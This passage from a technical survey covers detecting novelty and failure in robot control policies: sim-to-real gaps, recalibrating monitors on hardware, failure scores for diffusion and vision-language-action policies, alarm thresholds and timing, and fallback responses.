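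Other benchmarks widen the range of novelty. *NovelCraft* (2022) is a dataset of scenes from a modified version of Minecraft in which an agent gathers materials to build a pogo stick. One of the dataset's tasks is to detect novelty from images. *NovPhy* (2023) covers physical reasoning and uses a hierarchy of eight levels of novelty. According to the paper, the changes in NovGrid cover only the first two levels. *NovelGym* (2024) lets researchers design new tasks and novelties for agents that plan, learn or do both.

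Testing the fifteen detectors on worlds like these could well change their ranking. A key that fails to turn produces one very strange step among many normal ones. If normal steps score 0.8 on average and the failed key scores 10, a 20-step average rises only to about 1.3, while a detector that judges each step alone would use the full 10. The averaging that helped most in November may therefore hide this kind of novelty, unless the agent keeps trying the key.

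## Differences between the simulator and the real robot

In all of those benchmarks, a clean episode matches the policy's training conditions exactly, but on a physical robot it never does, because the policy usually trained in a simulator that only approximates the robot. Engineers call this difference the *simulation-to-reality gap*, and a monitor has to distinguish it from new problems.

Walking robots are usually trained in simulation. In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained a policy for a four-legged robot on 1.2 billion simulated steps. At the policy's 100 decisions per second, that is 139 days of walking, which one desktop computer simulated in about a day. An untrained policy also falls constantly, which breaks real hardware but does no harm in a simulator.

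*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) lists friction, motor response, compliance (how far parts give under load) and delay as sources of the gap between simulator and robot. According to *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025), most simulators also make actions take effect instantly and often give the policy the true state, while real sensors miss part of it. Rendered images also look different from camera images. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) warns that a policy may learn to depend on the simulator's mistakes and then do well only where those mistakes exist. *Position* (2026) notes that the gap also changes over time, because wear gradually alters a real robot's dynamics.

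### A standing error and a new one

Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, flew a 600-gram quadcopter around the corners of a small square, both in simulation and in reality. Their detector used DreamerV3, a successor to the world model described earlier, and measured the error in its predictions over the next 16 steps. In simulation, the error stayed below 0.25 until a sudden push raised it above 0.5. On the real drone, the error was larger and noisier throughout, and the predicted vertical speed was persistently wrong, probably because the real drone climbed more slowly than the simulated one. The error still peaked clearly when the real drone was hit with a broomstick.

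The experiment shows a single real flight and uses no detection threshold, so it gives no detection rate. It does distinguish between the robot's normal difference from the simulator and a recent change, both of which an operator wants to know about.

Suppose a model trained in simulation predicts a drone's climb rate. In simulation its errors average zero with a standard deviation of 0.02 metres per second, so the designer sets the alarm at an error of 0.06 in either direction. The real drone climbs 0.10 slower than predicted on average, with a standard deviation of 0.03. One fault, an extra load, slows the climb by another 0.12, and a second, dropped cargo, speeds it up by 0.12. The table gives the share of steps that raise an alarm.

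| Detector | Clean real flight | Extra load | Dropped cargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold from simulation (0.06) | 91% | 100% | 10% |
| Threshold raised to 0.19 | 0.1% | 84% | 0% |
| Subtract the usual 0.10, then use a threshold of 0.09 | 0.3% | 84% | 84% |

With the threshold set in the simulator, the alarm goes off nearly all the time, and less often after the drone has lost its cargo than before. Raising the threshold stops the false alarms, but the detector then misses any fault that pushes the robot back towards the simulator's behaviour. Subtracting the standing error avoids both problems.

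### Recalibrating on real runs

The standing error is rarely a single number, because it depends on what the robot is doing. Yu and Liu (2026), in *Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation*, write the real next state as

$$s_{t+1} = f_\psi(s_t,a_t) + g_\phi(s_t,a_t) + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $f_\psi$ is the simulator with physical parameters $\psi$ such as mass and friction, $g_\phi$ is the *residual* that remains after tuning those parameters, and $\varepsilon_t$ is noise. A designer can use this split to build a monitor in four steps:

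1. Run the policy on the real robot with a person ready to stop it, and record readings and commands.
2. Subtract the simulator's prediction from each recorded next state, and fit a model of the difference as a function of state and action.
3. Apply the simulator and the residual model together to clean real runs that played no part in the fitting, and set the threshold from the errors that remain.
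4. Monitor new runs with the same corrected prediction.

The size of the fitted residual measures the standing gap, and the corrected error shows whether something new has happened.

A residual model can need very little data. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) fitted their models to about 50 seconds of real flight. For the dynamics, they predicted the acceleration missing from the simulator by averaging its values at the five most similar of 800 to 1,000 recorded moments. Errors in the drone's estimate of its own position were more random, so they used Gaussian processes, which give a spread of possible errors instead of one value. They added both models to the simulator and trained the policy further. The drone, Swift, then won 15 of 25 races against three human champions.

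Kaufmann and colleagues used the residuals to improve the policy, not to detect novel conditions, but one of their checks is relevant to monitoring. When they collected new real data with the improved policy, fitted the residuals again and retrained, the lap time changed by only about 0.02 seconds. This suggests that the residuals did not depend much on which version of the policy flew, at least on one track. The corrected error means little in unfamiliar states, however, because the correction averages the five nearest recorded moments even when none of them is close.

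The fitting also needed an external motion-capture system to measure the drone's true position. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (Dao and Fern, 2026) avoids this by comparing the overall distribution of joint readings and actions on the robot with that in simulation, without matching individual moments. The method used under five minutes of real data to adjust the simulator enough to substantially reduce a legged robot's drift. Such a comparison measures the persistent gap between the simulator and the robot with little data and equipment, but it would miss a pure delay for the same reason that detectors of single readings do.

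### A humanoid with a recalibrated monitor

In *RAPT*, Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough hardware test of a monitor for learned policies. They trained a recurrent network on simulated runs of the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. The network compresses the recent history of readings and reconstructs the current readings, giving a mean and a variance for each. The score $\ell_{t,i}$ of reading $i$ at time $t$ is its negative log-likelihood, which is high when the reading falls far outside the range the network predicts.

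They then recorded three clean one-minute runs on the real robot, about 9,000 steps, and used them only to set thresholds. The monitor raises an alarm when

$$\ell_{t,i} > \tau_i + 5\sigma_i \;\text{ for any } i, \quad\text{or}\quad \bar\ell_t > \tau + 3\sigma,$$

where $\tau_i$ is the highest score of reading $i$ in the clean runs, $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of that score, and $\bar\ell_t$, $\tau$ and $\sigma$ are the same quantities for the average over all readings. A separate check on whether readings stay within their normal range can also raise the alarm.

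In 78 runs on the real robot, the monitor caught 56 of the 63 faults, which included pushes, payloads, failed motors and added delay. It raised a false alarm in one of the 15 clean runs, which lasted up to ten minutes and included some from the day after calibration. The best rivals caught 18 faults with two false alarms. The rivals scored the recorded runs afterwards, so if an alarm from Munn and colleagues' monitor had ended a run, a slower detector had no chance to catch the fault later. The monitor's lead may therefore be somewhat smaller than it looks.

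One false alarm in 15 runs on the real robot is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.2% to 32%. In simulation, Munn and colleagues compared detectors at a false-positive rate of 0.5% of episodes, where their detector caught 72% of faults and the best alternative caught 38%. Confirming a 0.5% rate on the robot would take about 600 fault-free runs without an alarm.

Their recalibration raises the thresholds without subtracting the standing error, as in the middle row of the drone table, so it could miss a fault that happens to cancel the gap. It also accepts as normal whatever was already wrong during the three minutes of calibration. Thresholds set in simulation are useful because they leave the gap visible. Munn and colleagues found badly tuned wrist motors during setup, and Domberg and Schildbach likewise found flipped coordinate axes from their prediction errors. It is sensible to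 start with the simulator's thresholds, fix any mistakes they reveal, and only then recalibrate on the robot.

### Training over many simulated robots

Designers can also prepare the policy for the gap through domain randomisation, which gives mass, friction, sensor noise and other parameters new values in each simulated episode. The policy should then work on the real robot if the robot's parameters fall within the ranges used in training, a condition that Danesh and colleagues state. Choosing the ranges is hard, and *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) describes a way to change them automatically as training progresses.

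Randomising a simulator's parameters does not help with an effect that the simulator lacks. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), policies trained with domain randomisation walked on a slippery, uneven laboratory floor but fell on a soft gym mat six centimetres thick, regardless of training seed. Policies trained with disturbances added to the joint torques crossed the mat every time.

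Domain randomisation widens the range of behaviour that a detector fitted to the same simulated episodes treats as normal. Suppose a 12-kilogram robot pushes forward with a force of 60 newtons and accelerates at 5.0 metres per second squared. With a 3-kilogram load, it accelerates at 4.0. A detector fitted to the unloaded robot, with a typical error of 0.1, would place the loaded one ten standard deviations from normal. If training instead covers loads from 0 to 6 kilograms, a detector that cannot determine the load predicts about 4.05, with a standard deviation of 0.49. The loaded robot then looks normal, and the unloaded robot is almost two standard deviations from the mean.

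This is reasonable if the operator doesn't care about loads. If an unexpected load matters, the detector needs either clean data from this particular robot or a way to infer the robot's current load.

### Inferring the hidden parameters

Kumar and colleagues built such an inference into their policy. During training, a network compresses 17 facts about the simulated world, including friction, payload and the strength of each motor, into a vector $z$ of eight numbers, which the policy receives along with its readings. A real robot cannot observe those facts. A second network, the *adaptation module*, therefore learns in simulation to estimate the vector from the last 50 readings and actions, or half a second of walking:

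$$\hat z_t = h(x_{t-50:t-1},\, a_{t-50:t-1}).$$

This works because the difference between commanded and actual movements depends on the conditions. In one real trial, the robot walked onto an oily plastic sheet with plastic on its feet. Two of the eight numbers in $\hat z_t$ shifted when it began to slip, and they stayed shifted after it had regained its stride. An alarm on $\hat z_t$ would have had a lasting signal to detect, but Kumar and colleagues did not test one.

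Raising an alarm whenever the inferred value leaves the training range can fail in two ways. The robot may still perform well outside that range. Training covered payloads up to 6 kilograms, but the real robot carried up to 12, its own weight, with a high success rate. The estimate may also stay inside the range when the true value is outside it, because the network only learned to output values within the range.

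Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*, provide evidence on the second weakness from a real crane. Their network infers a vector describing the motors and payload, and a world model uses it to predict the next state. Both were trained entirely in simulation, with motor strength varying from 50% to 150% of normal. One anomaly score measures how far the inferred vector is from a reference, and the other does the same for recent prediction errors. Both references come from clean runs on the real crane, so they already include the constant difference between the simulator and the crane.

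Five people drove the crane through 240 runs, of which 80 had no disturbance, 40 had a blow to the payload or cable, and 120 had a motor slowed to 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of its speed. The inferred vector mostly detected the 75% and 50% cases, which lay within the training range, and it detected fewer stopped motors than motors at 25%. Prediction error detected more cases as the motor got slower, and it was also much better than the inferred vector at detecting blows.

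Inferred values detect shifts within the training range better than departures from it, so they should be used alongside prediction error. The world model also has to keep predicting as if conditions were normal. When Beddow and colleagues let it use the latest inferred vector, it adapted to the fault, and the average precision of prediction error (the AUPRC in the earlier comparison) fell from 0.90 to 0.81. The inferred vector can also help with diagnosis, since it identified the faulty motor in 88% of cases from camera data alone. However, it took about four seconds to settle, which is fast enough for a worn motor but too slow for a falling robot.

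People drove the crane in place of a learned policy, so the study provides little evidence about how a policy's reactions affect detection. Beddow and colleagues also warn that a harmless move to new conditions, such as different terrain for a mobile robot, may cause false alarms until someone records a new reference.

### Comparing the robot with its own recent past

Yu and Liu's detector compares a two-second window of normal operation with the current window and estimates whether the physical conditions differ, so it doesn't need a fixed reference for the dynamics. If both windows come from the same robot, the constant gap between the simulator and the robot is in both and largely cancels. The detector can miss slow changes, such as gradual wear, because they leave little difference between the windows.

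Yu and Liu trained the detector in one simulator, set its threshold for a 1% false-positive rate, and tested it in another simulator with different contact physics. On flat ground, it detected 97% of altered windows with a 1% false-positive rate. On rough ground, it detected 80%, and the false-positive rate rose to 7%, or about two false alarms a minute. Since the false-positive rate can rise this much between simulators, a threshold set in simulation is unlikely to be reliable on a real robot.

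They also drove a real four-wheeled robot with a broken wheel axle over laboratory floors, snow, mud and wet grass. The detector flagged all 2,160 trajectories, but every trajectory involved the broken axle, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored the same. The inferred parameters are more convincing because the near-zero damping of one wheel correctly identified it as the broken one.

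### Results that exist only in simulation

All the results given so far for PEDM, DEXTER, DEEDEE and ACTI come from simulators. Even some work on the gap between simulators and real robots does not use hardware. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (2025) measures the difference between a set of equations and a simulator, and leaves the real world to future work.

Detectors may rank differently on a real robot. Simulated benchmarks usually give the detector exact readings, which favours methods based on prediction error. On the crane, a plain transformer world model scored by prediction error alone had an average precision of 0.84 with motion-capture measurements but 0.41 with camera measurements of the same runs. The average precision of Beddow and colleagues' inferred vector fell only from 0.76 to 0.69. Noisy sensors may therefore favour a detector that gathers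 evidence over several seconds.

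## Detecting novelty and failure in diffusion and vision-language-action robot policies

The walking robots and the drone in the last section ran policies trained with reinforcement learning for a single skill. Robots that fold towels, stack blocks or clear tables more often run larger diffusion or vision-language-action policies.

A *diffusion policy* generates a short sequence of future actions, called an *action chunk*. It starts from random noise, which a neural network removes in small steps, guided by camera images and joint readings, until a usable action sequence remains. Some policies use *flow matching*, a related method that usually needs fewer steps. The robot carries out the first part of the chunk, then generates a new chunk from its latest images.

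A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the carrot in the bowl", and outputs actions. It starts from a model already trained on large collections of images and text, so it can attempt many tasks. *SAFE* (2025) reports that these models have success rates of 80–90% on training tasks and 30–60% on new ones.

Engineers train most of these policies to imitate human demonstrations. Some also use reinforcement learning, and *GUARD* (2026) cites several methods that do so for diffusion policies. With or without reinforcement learning, the detection problem is the same as for the lander, because the robot's actions produce its next inputs. But nearly all the evidence below comes from policies trained by imitation, and *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* leaves reinforcement learning to future work.

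Unlike in fault-injection tests, researchers usually label a whole episode as a success or a failure, so AUROC measures how well a detector separates failed episodes from successful ones. Many studies report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures that raise an alarm and the share of successes that don't. Random guessing gives 50%.

### Novelty without failure, and failure without novelty

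Xu, Nguyen and colleagues trained a robot to clean up spills with white and grey towels, then gave it a green one. It usually failed but sometimes cleaned up the spill, so novelty does not always cause failure. A robot can also fail without novelty. For example, if it is told to put away the cup but puts away the bowl, it has failed even though every image and movement is familiar.

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) shows that novelty can be a misleading sign of failure. Two simulated robots had to close a box whose dimensions differed from those in training, and they succeeded in 41% of attempts. Three detectors that compared image features with those of clean episodes raised an alarm in every attempt, including the successful ones. The same kind of detector did well on another task, pushing a T-shaped block, because the unfamiliar states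 happened to be the ones where the policy failed.

A useful failure score must therefore rank a familiar failure above an unfamiliar success. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* tested this by sorting episodes into four groups, by outcome and by whether the conditions were new. On average, its own two scores ranked the groups in the right order. However, a detector can score failures higher on average and still raise many false alarms. In the same tests, a detector based on distance to clusters of familiar observations did so, raising an alarm in 76% of successful episodes.

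### Scores for unfamiliar observations

The simplest approach is to treat novelty as a warning of failure and try to make the novelty score as good as possible. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, compared nine scores of this general type, none of which needs examples of failure. Their own score, logpZO, uses flow matching in reverse:

1. Train a network on successful episodes to turn the policy's observations into random noise from a bell curve.
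2. During a new episode, pass the current observation $O_t$ through the network to get a point $Z_t$.
3. Use the squared length $\lVert Z_t\rVert^2$ as the score.

A familiar observation maps to a typical noise vector, whose squared length is close to the number of dimensions. An unfamiliar one should map to a longer vector. Measuring this length takes less computation and is more stable than calculating the observation's probability, which requires a quantity that is hard to estimate in high dimensions.

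The tests covered four simulated tasks and two tasks on a real two-armed robot, folding a towel and cleaning a spill. Novel conditions included raising the camera by 10 centimetres mid-episode, crumpling the towel and adding an unfamiliar spatula. The best score in each test averaged about 76% balanced accuracy in simulation and 74% on the robot. These figures somewhat overstate practical performance, because nobody knows in advance which score will be best. The most consistent scores were logpZO and random network distillation (RND), the copying error described earlier.

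Xu and colleagues noticed that the learned scores sometimes depended more on simple readings, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the images. This would help detect a dropped object but do little to detect a misplaced one.

### Disagreement between successive plans

When a policy plans actions in chunks rather than one at a time, a monitor can compare overlapping plans. Suppose a policy plans eight actions, the robot carries out four, and the policy then plans eight more. The last four actions of the old plan cover the same moments as the first four of the new one. If the plans disagree, the policy may be behaving erratically.

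Comparing one old plan with one new plan is risky, because a policy may have two good ways to pass an obstacle and pick either at random. The method of Agia and colleagues, called STAC, instead samples many plans at each step and compares the two *distributions* over the shared moments. It adds up the differences:

$$\eta_t = \sum_{i=0}^{j-1} \hat D\big(\bar\pi_{ik},\, \tilde\pi_{(i+1)k}\big), \qquad t = jk.$$

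Here $k$ is the number of actions the robot carries out per plan, $\bar\pi_{ik}$ and $\tilde\pi_{(i+1)k}$ are the older and newer plans' distributions over the overlap, and $\hat D$ measures the distance between them. On the box-closing task, the best version of STAC caught 99% of failures and raised an alarm in 6% of successes.

STAC misses failures in which the robot consistently does the wrong thing. When the policy mostly stalled or drifted in a consistent way, STAC detected only 44% of failures. Agia and colleagues therefore ran it alongside a vision-language model that judged from video whether the task was progressing. The combination, called Sentinel, detected 93%. On a real robot pushing a chair, it detected all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successes. The vision-language model took about 14 seconds per answer at the time, which is tolerable when a robot has stalled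 but too slow when it is about to hit something.

Adding up the differences can raise an alarm just because an episode has run long. Suppose the score grows by 1 at every new plan, a successful episode takes 50 plans, and the threshold is 60. A failing robot that keeps going until the time limit crosses the threshold at plan 60, even if its plans are no less consistent than usual. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* found that cumulative scores did best on tasks where failures last much longer than successes, and Xu and colleagues found that STAC usually raised its alarm after a successful episode would have ended. They also measured 1.45 seconds per step for STAC with 256 sampled plans, against about 0.04 seconds for logpZO.

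Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, avoid the sampling. Their score compares the plan the robot was following with the next one, and divides the gap by how far the new plan moves the gripper. If the two plans differ by 0.2 centimetres, the result is 0.2 for a careful movement of 1 centimetre and 0.02 for a sweep of 10 centimetres. They then smooth it:

$$s_t = 0.9\,s_{t-1} + 0.1\,\hat s_t.$$

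One sudden change of plan with $\hat s_t = 1$ raises the smoothed score by only 0.1, while ten in a row raise it to 0.65. A policy can therefore switch once between two good routes without triggering an alarm. The full detector, which adds 1 to 3 milliseconds to each plan, also raises an alarm when the Mahalanobis distance of the policy's last-layer features is too large.

They tested it on six real tasks with about 80 episodes each, and on a simulated benchmark with many altered conditions. Plan disagreement worked better when the robot's motion became jerky, and feature distance worked better when the robot kept repeating a failed grasp. On the simulated benchmark, plan disagreement alone had slightly higher average precision than the combination, but the combination raised alarms earlier on X-VLA, one of the two policies. STAC had the best average precision of the six detectors on X-VLA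 and the worst on the other policy, π0.5, so a consistency score that works well on one policy may work poorly on another.

### When two good plans look like uncertainty

Another signal is the spread among plans sampled at the same moment, but variance can be a misleading measure of it. Suppose a robot can grasp a cup from either side, and of ten sampled plans, five go 10 centimetres left and five go 10 centimetres right. The standard deviation is 10 centimetres, although each plan is good. If the policy is instead completely uncertain where to go, and its ten plans end at points spaced 1 centimetre apart, from 4.5 centimetres left to 4.5 centimetres right, the standard deviation is only 2.9 centimetres.

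Entropy, the score applied earlier to action probabilities, gives the opposite ranking. The calculation divides the positions into bins 1 centimetre wide and treats the share of plans that end in each bin as that bin's probability. The two-sided grasp fills two bins and has an entropy of 0.69, while the aimless policy fills ten and has an entropy of 2.30. FIPER, the detector from *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, applies this calculation to each future step and each direction of movement, and adds up the results.

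FIPER combines the entropy score with RND on the policy's representation of the images, and it raises an alarm only when both scores, each summed over a recent window, are too high. Its RND predictor network is somewhat larger than the target network, which Nikulin and colleagues deliberately avoided. On three simulated and two real tasks, FIPER had an average balanced accuracy of 78%, compared with 69% for logpZO and 68% for STAC. FIPER's results ranged from 66% on sorting blocks to 96% on pushing a chair.

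Requiring both alarms makes sense if failures nearly always involve both unfamiliar images and scattered plans. When either score could trigger the alarm, using time-varying thresholds, the detector caught every failure but also flagged 95% of successes. Sentinel and the detector of Seligmann and colleagues accept either alarm because their two signals catch different failures. This works when each signal rarely raises a false alarm, while requiring both can make signals with frequent false alarms usable.

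### Thresholds that change during an episode

Like the lander's scores, all of these rise and fall during a normal episode, so many robot detectors use a threshold that varies with time,

$$\eta_t = \mu_t + b_t,$$

where $\mu_t$ is the average score of successful episodes at step $t$ and $b_t$ is a margin. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) sets the width from how far each calibration episode strays from the average profile at its worst moment, and takes a high quantile of those distances. Because the calculation uses whole episodes, it can limit false alarms per episode.

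Suppose a score is normally about 1 but rises to 5 during the grasp at step 30, and scores in successful episodes differ from this pattern by at most 1. A constant threshold must be 6 to avoid false alarms, while one that varies over time can be 6 during the grasp and 2 elsewhere, which is low enough to catch a bad placement that scores 3. But the timing of events can vary, as it did for the lander's touchdowns. If the robot grasps 15 steps late in one calibration episode, the score differs from the usual pattern by about 4. Covering that episode raises the varying threshold to about 5 outside the grasp, so it misses the bad placement. Seligmann and colleagues use a constant threshold because episodes of their drawer task vary a lot in length.

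In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) try to solve the problem by measuring time as a share of the episode or by dividing the episode into stages. This aligns slow and fast episodes, but a deployed robot does not know in advance how long its episode will last.

The comparison of thresholds for FIPER shows the trade-off:

| Threshold | Failures caught | Successes with a false alarm | Average alarm time, as a share of the longest episode |
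|---|---|---|---|
| One constant, from each episode's highest score | 59% | 13% | 0.45 |
| Varying, with a margin for whole episodes | 72% | 16% | 0.47 |
| Varying, with a separate quantile at each step | 91% | 35% | 0.30 |

The thresholds in the last row gave the earliest alarms, mainly because they were looser. A quantile at each step limits false alarms per step, not per episode. The thresholds in the first two rows should have kept false alarms to at most 10% of successes but did not. One likely cause is that the test included successes under altered conditions, which the guarantee does not cover. Another is that the same successful episodes were used to train the RND score and set its threshold, which probably made the calibration scores too low.

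*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) calibrates on only 19 successful episodes per task. With so few episodes, its 5% limit leads to the highest-score rule described earlier, so one unusual success can make the threshold far too lenient.

Calibrated thresholds can fail when conditions change. When Xu and colleagues set thresholds from clean episodes on their real robot and then changed the towel, most detectors flagged nearly every episode. Thresholds set from successful episodes with the new towel worked better, but those episodes have to be collected first. Xu and colleagues suggest that many of the flagged successes were slow or jerky and perhaps should count as failures. That is reasonable if the operator cares about smooth movement, but it makes the detector's errors harder to count. *SAFECAST* (2026) finds that training and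 calibrating a detector on deliberately altered episodes can make it more reliable under such shifts.

### Learning from labelled failures

VLAs are constantly given new tasks, so a detector that treats novelty as failure will keep interrupting them. *SAFE* is based on the observation that when a VLA fails, its internal features move into roughly the same region whatever the task. In one example, the features stay outside this region until the robot drops a pot, then enter it. If this pattern holds generally, a small classifier trained on some tasks should detect failure on others.

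The detector takes features $e_1,\dots,e_t$ from the last layer of the VLA. One version gives each step a number between 0 and 1 and adds them up:

$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma\big(g(e_\tau)\big).$$

Here $g$ is a small network and $\sigma$ maps its output to the range from 0 to 1. Training raises the score in failed episodes and lowers it in successful ones. The other version uses a recurrent network. Both versions need only one label per episode.

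On tasks the detector had not seen, the two versions had average AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.77 across four simulated settings, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative, a distance to stored features. On familiar tasks they had almost no advantage, at about 0.82 against 0.81. Even on new tasks, with the VLA π0 on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated household tasks, a simple measure of spread in the gripper commands did slightly better than either version.

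Labelling a whole episode as a failure mislabels its good parts, such as a robot's correct grasp of a carrot before it misses the bowl. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, train a recurrent detector with two rules. First, the detector's highest score in a failed episode should exceed its highest score in a successful one by a margin. Second, within a failed episode, the average score after the steepest rise should exceed the average before it. The detector therefore learns where the failure begins without anyone marking that point. In their tests, it beat training with uniform labels by about 19 percentage points. Most of the performance came from the first rule, and the second added 2 to 3 points.

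The table gives balanced accuracy on tasks that the detectors had not seen:

| Policy and tasks | Mahalanobis distance | logpZO | SAFE, summed version | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated household tasks | 0.513 | 0.545 | 0.775 | 0.834 |
| π0, simulated household tasks | 0.634 | 0.681 | 0.801 | 0.892 |
| π0.5, a different simulated benchmark | 0.611 | 0.674 | 0.641 | 0.713 |
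| π0.5, real robot with cubes | 0.681 | 0.660 | 0.797 | 0.914 |
| π0.5, real robot in a toy kitchen | 0.630 | 0.837 | 0.878 | 0.972 |

These thresholds allowed false alarms in 15% to 25% of successful episodes, which would annoy most operators. The table also can't show how much labels help, because Park and colleagues gave the distance and density detectors failure data too, to make the comparison fair.

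*Progress Probes P^2* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison, in which only SAFE received failure labels. With all six simulated tasks in the training data, logpZO had an AUROC of 0.904 and SAFE had 0.930. When three of the tasks were new to the detectors, logpZO fell to 0.634 and SAFE only to 0.896. The entropy score from FIPER rose from 0.793 to 0.843. It learns nothing from particular tasks, so it does not depend on having seen them before. Failure labels therefore seem to matter little on familiar tasks and a good deal on new ones, although the entropy of sampled plans may work nearly as well without them.

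Labeled examples are harder to collect on a real robot, where failures can break things. *SAFE* used 30 failed and 30 successful episodes for each of 13 real tasks. Xu and colleagues raise the concern that such a classifier may also miss kinds of failure absent from its training examples.

Bhardwaj and colleagues propose a substitute for failure labels. In a successful episode, the share of the task that remains falls steadily from 1 to 0, so every step has a label for free. They train a linear probe to read this share from the activations of π0.5. The score is the reading minus the share that should remain by now:

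$$s_t = \hat\zeta_t - \Big(1 - \frac{t}{\mu_T}\Big),$$

where $\mu_T$ is the average length of a successful episode. If that average is 200 steps, a quarter of the task should remain at step 150. A reading of 0.6 gives a score of 0.35, which means the robot is far behind. On six real tasks, the AUROC was 0.78.

This can catch a robot that stalls without behaving erratically, which novelty scores miss, but it does so slowly. If a robot that was on schedule stops making progress, the score rises by $1/\mu_T$ per step. With a threshold of 0.2, the alarm comes 40 steps later, a fifth of a normal episode. A robot that works slowly but correctly would also trigger the alarm.

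### How early the alarm comes

Agia and colleagues aim to detect failures as they happen. Later papers describe their goal as predicting failures, which would give a fallback more time. Most report the average time of the first alarm as a share of the episode, which can be misleading. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) points out that a detector can get an early average by raising an alarm at the start of every episode, or by raising alarms in very few episodes. In the chair-pushing test of *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, the cluster detector had the earliest possible alarm time, 0.00, but its balanced accuracy was 50%, which is chance level.

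Liu and colleagues try to detect failures earlier by judging actions before the robot carries them out. They train one network to estimate the risk of failure from the camera images, and another to predict the first network's internal summary of the scene after the proposed actions. The monitor raises an alarm if the estimated risk is too high for either the present or the predicted scene. Both networks need labelled failures.

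With the policy OpenVLA on the simulated household tasks, Liu and colleagues' monitor raised its first alarm 33% of the way through a failed episode on average, counting missed failures as 100%. The summed version of SAFE raised its first alarm at 64% and FIPER at 81%, but FIPER had a higher balanced accuracy than Liu and colleagues' monitor (0.808 against 0.770). With π0, their monitor and SAFE were practically tied on both measures. Looking ahead explains only part of the earlier detection, since the network that judged only the current images raised its first alarm at 45%, against 41% for the predictor alone.

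The rankings also vary between papers. On OpenVLA and the same benchmark, Park and colleagues reported a balanced accuracy of 0.775 to 0.823 for the summed version of SAFE, while Liu and colleagues reported 0.687. Different task splits and stricter thresholds probably explain much of this gap, which is larger than most new detectors' reported lead over their rivals.

An alarm early in an episode can still come after the failure has begun. For example, if failed episodes run to a 60-second limit and the robot drops a cup at 15 seconds, an alarm at 33% of the episode comes about five seconds after the drop. Measuring lead time therefore requires marking when each failure began. *SAFE* did this by hand and found that alarms could come before the failure in some settings. Park and colleagues had a language model mark the videos, and their alarms came close to the start of the failure. The surgical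 study reports alarms before the start separately and does not count them as detections, so an alarm credited as early detection in one paper may not count in another.

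## What the agent does after an alarm

Even an early alarm helps only if the system can respond to it. There are five main responses, and each has its own conditions.

| Response | What it needs | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Stop or do nothing | A state that stays safe without control | A lander in mid-flight, which would fall |
| Hand over to a simple controller whose behaviour engineers have verified | Working sensors, and a state from which the controller can succeed | A craft that has tilted too far for its engines to correct |
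| Hand over to a recovery policy that steers back to familiar states | Training in states close to failure | A fall into a position that the recovery training left out |
| Ask a person or a stronger agent | A helper who can respond in time | An emergency that lasts one second |
| Keep learning | Many attempts, and failures that do little harm | A spacecraft with one descent |

Research on safety mechanisms sometimes assumes that the agent has a workable fallback action. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, adapts a simulated car's safety threshold to changing conditions, but its theory assumes that such an action always exists.

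### How many alarms are real

Suppose 1% of episodes contain an anomaly, and a detector catches 95% of those but also raises an alarm in 5% of clean episodes. Out of 10,000 episodes, 100 are anomalous and produce 95 correct alarms. The other 9,900 are clean and produce 495 false ones. Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or about 16%, are real.

Most of these alarms are false because anomalies are rare. In a benchmark where half of the episodes are anomalous, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be real. Catching every anomaly would raise the share of real alarms only from 16% to 17%, while cutting false alarms to 0.5% of clean episodes would raise it to 66%. Mittag and colleagues warn that false alarms cause needless shutdowns or lead operators to ignore the monitor.

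### When to hand over

Whether a 16% chance justifies an intervention depends on the costs. Let $p$ be the probability, given the alarm, that carrying on would cause harm. Let $M$ be the cost of that harm and $F$ the cost of a needless intervention. If the fallback always works, the system should hand over when

$$p\,M > (1-p)\,F.$$

With $p = 0.16$, the harm must be more than about five times as bad as a needless intervention. A warehouse robot that pauses for a minute easily meets this condition, but an aircraft that abandons a landing may not. If the fallback works only with probability $q$, the left side becomes $p\,q\,M$, so a fallback that fails half the time doubles the required ratio. A mild response, such as slowing down, has a small $F$, so it can use a lower threshold while the detector gathers more evidence.

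*Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rotman, Schapira and Tamar, 2020) compared Pensieve, a learned controller that chooses the picture quality for each few seconds of streamed video, with a simple fallback rule based on how much video the player has already downloaded. The comparison used six sets of network conditions, two recorded on real mobile networks and four synthetic. Pensieve beat the rule whenever the training and test conditions matched, but when they differed it usually lost to the rule and sometimes did worse than choosing at random.

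They then compared three triggers for the handover: a novelty detector that looked at recent network speeds, disagreement among five agents, and disagreement among five value networks. For a fair comparison, they set the thresholds so that all three performed equally well when test conditions matched training. In those conditions, all three did better than the simple rule but worse than Pensieve alone, because they sometimes intervened needlessly.

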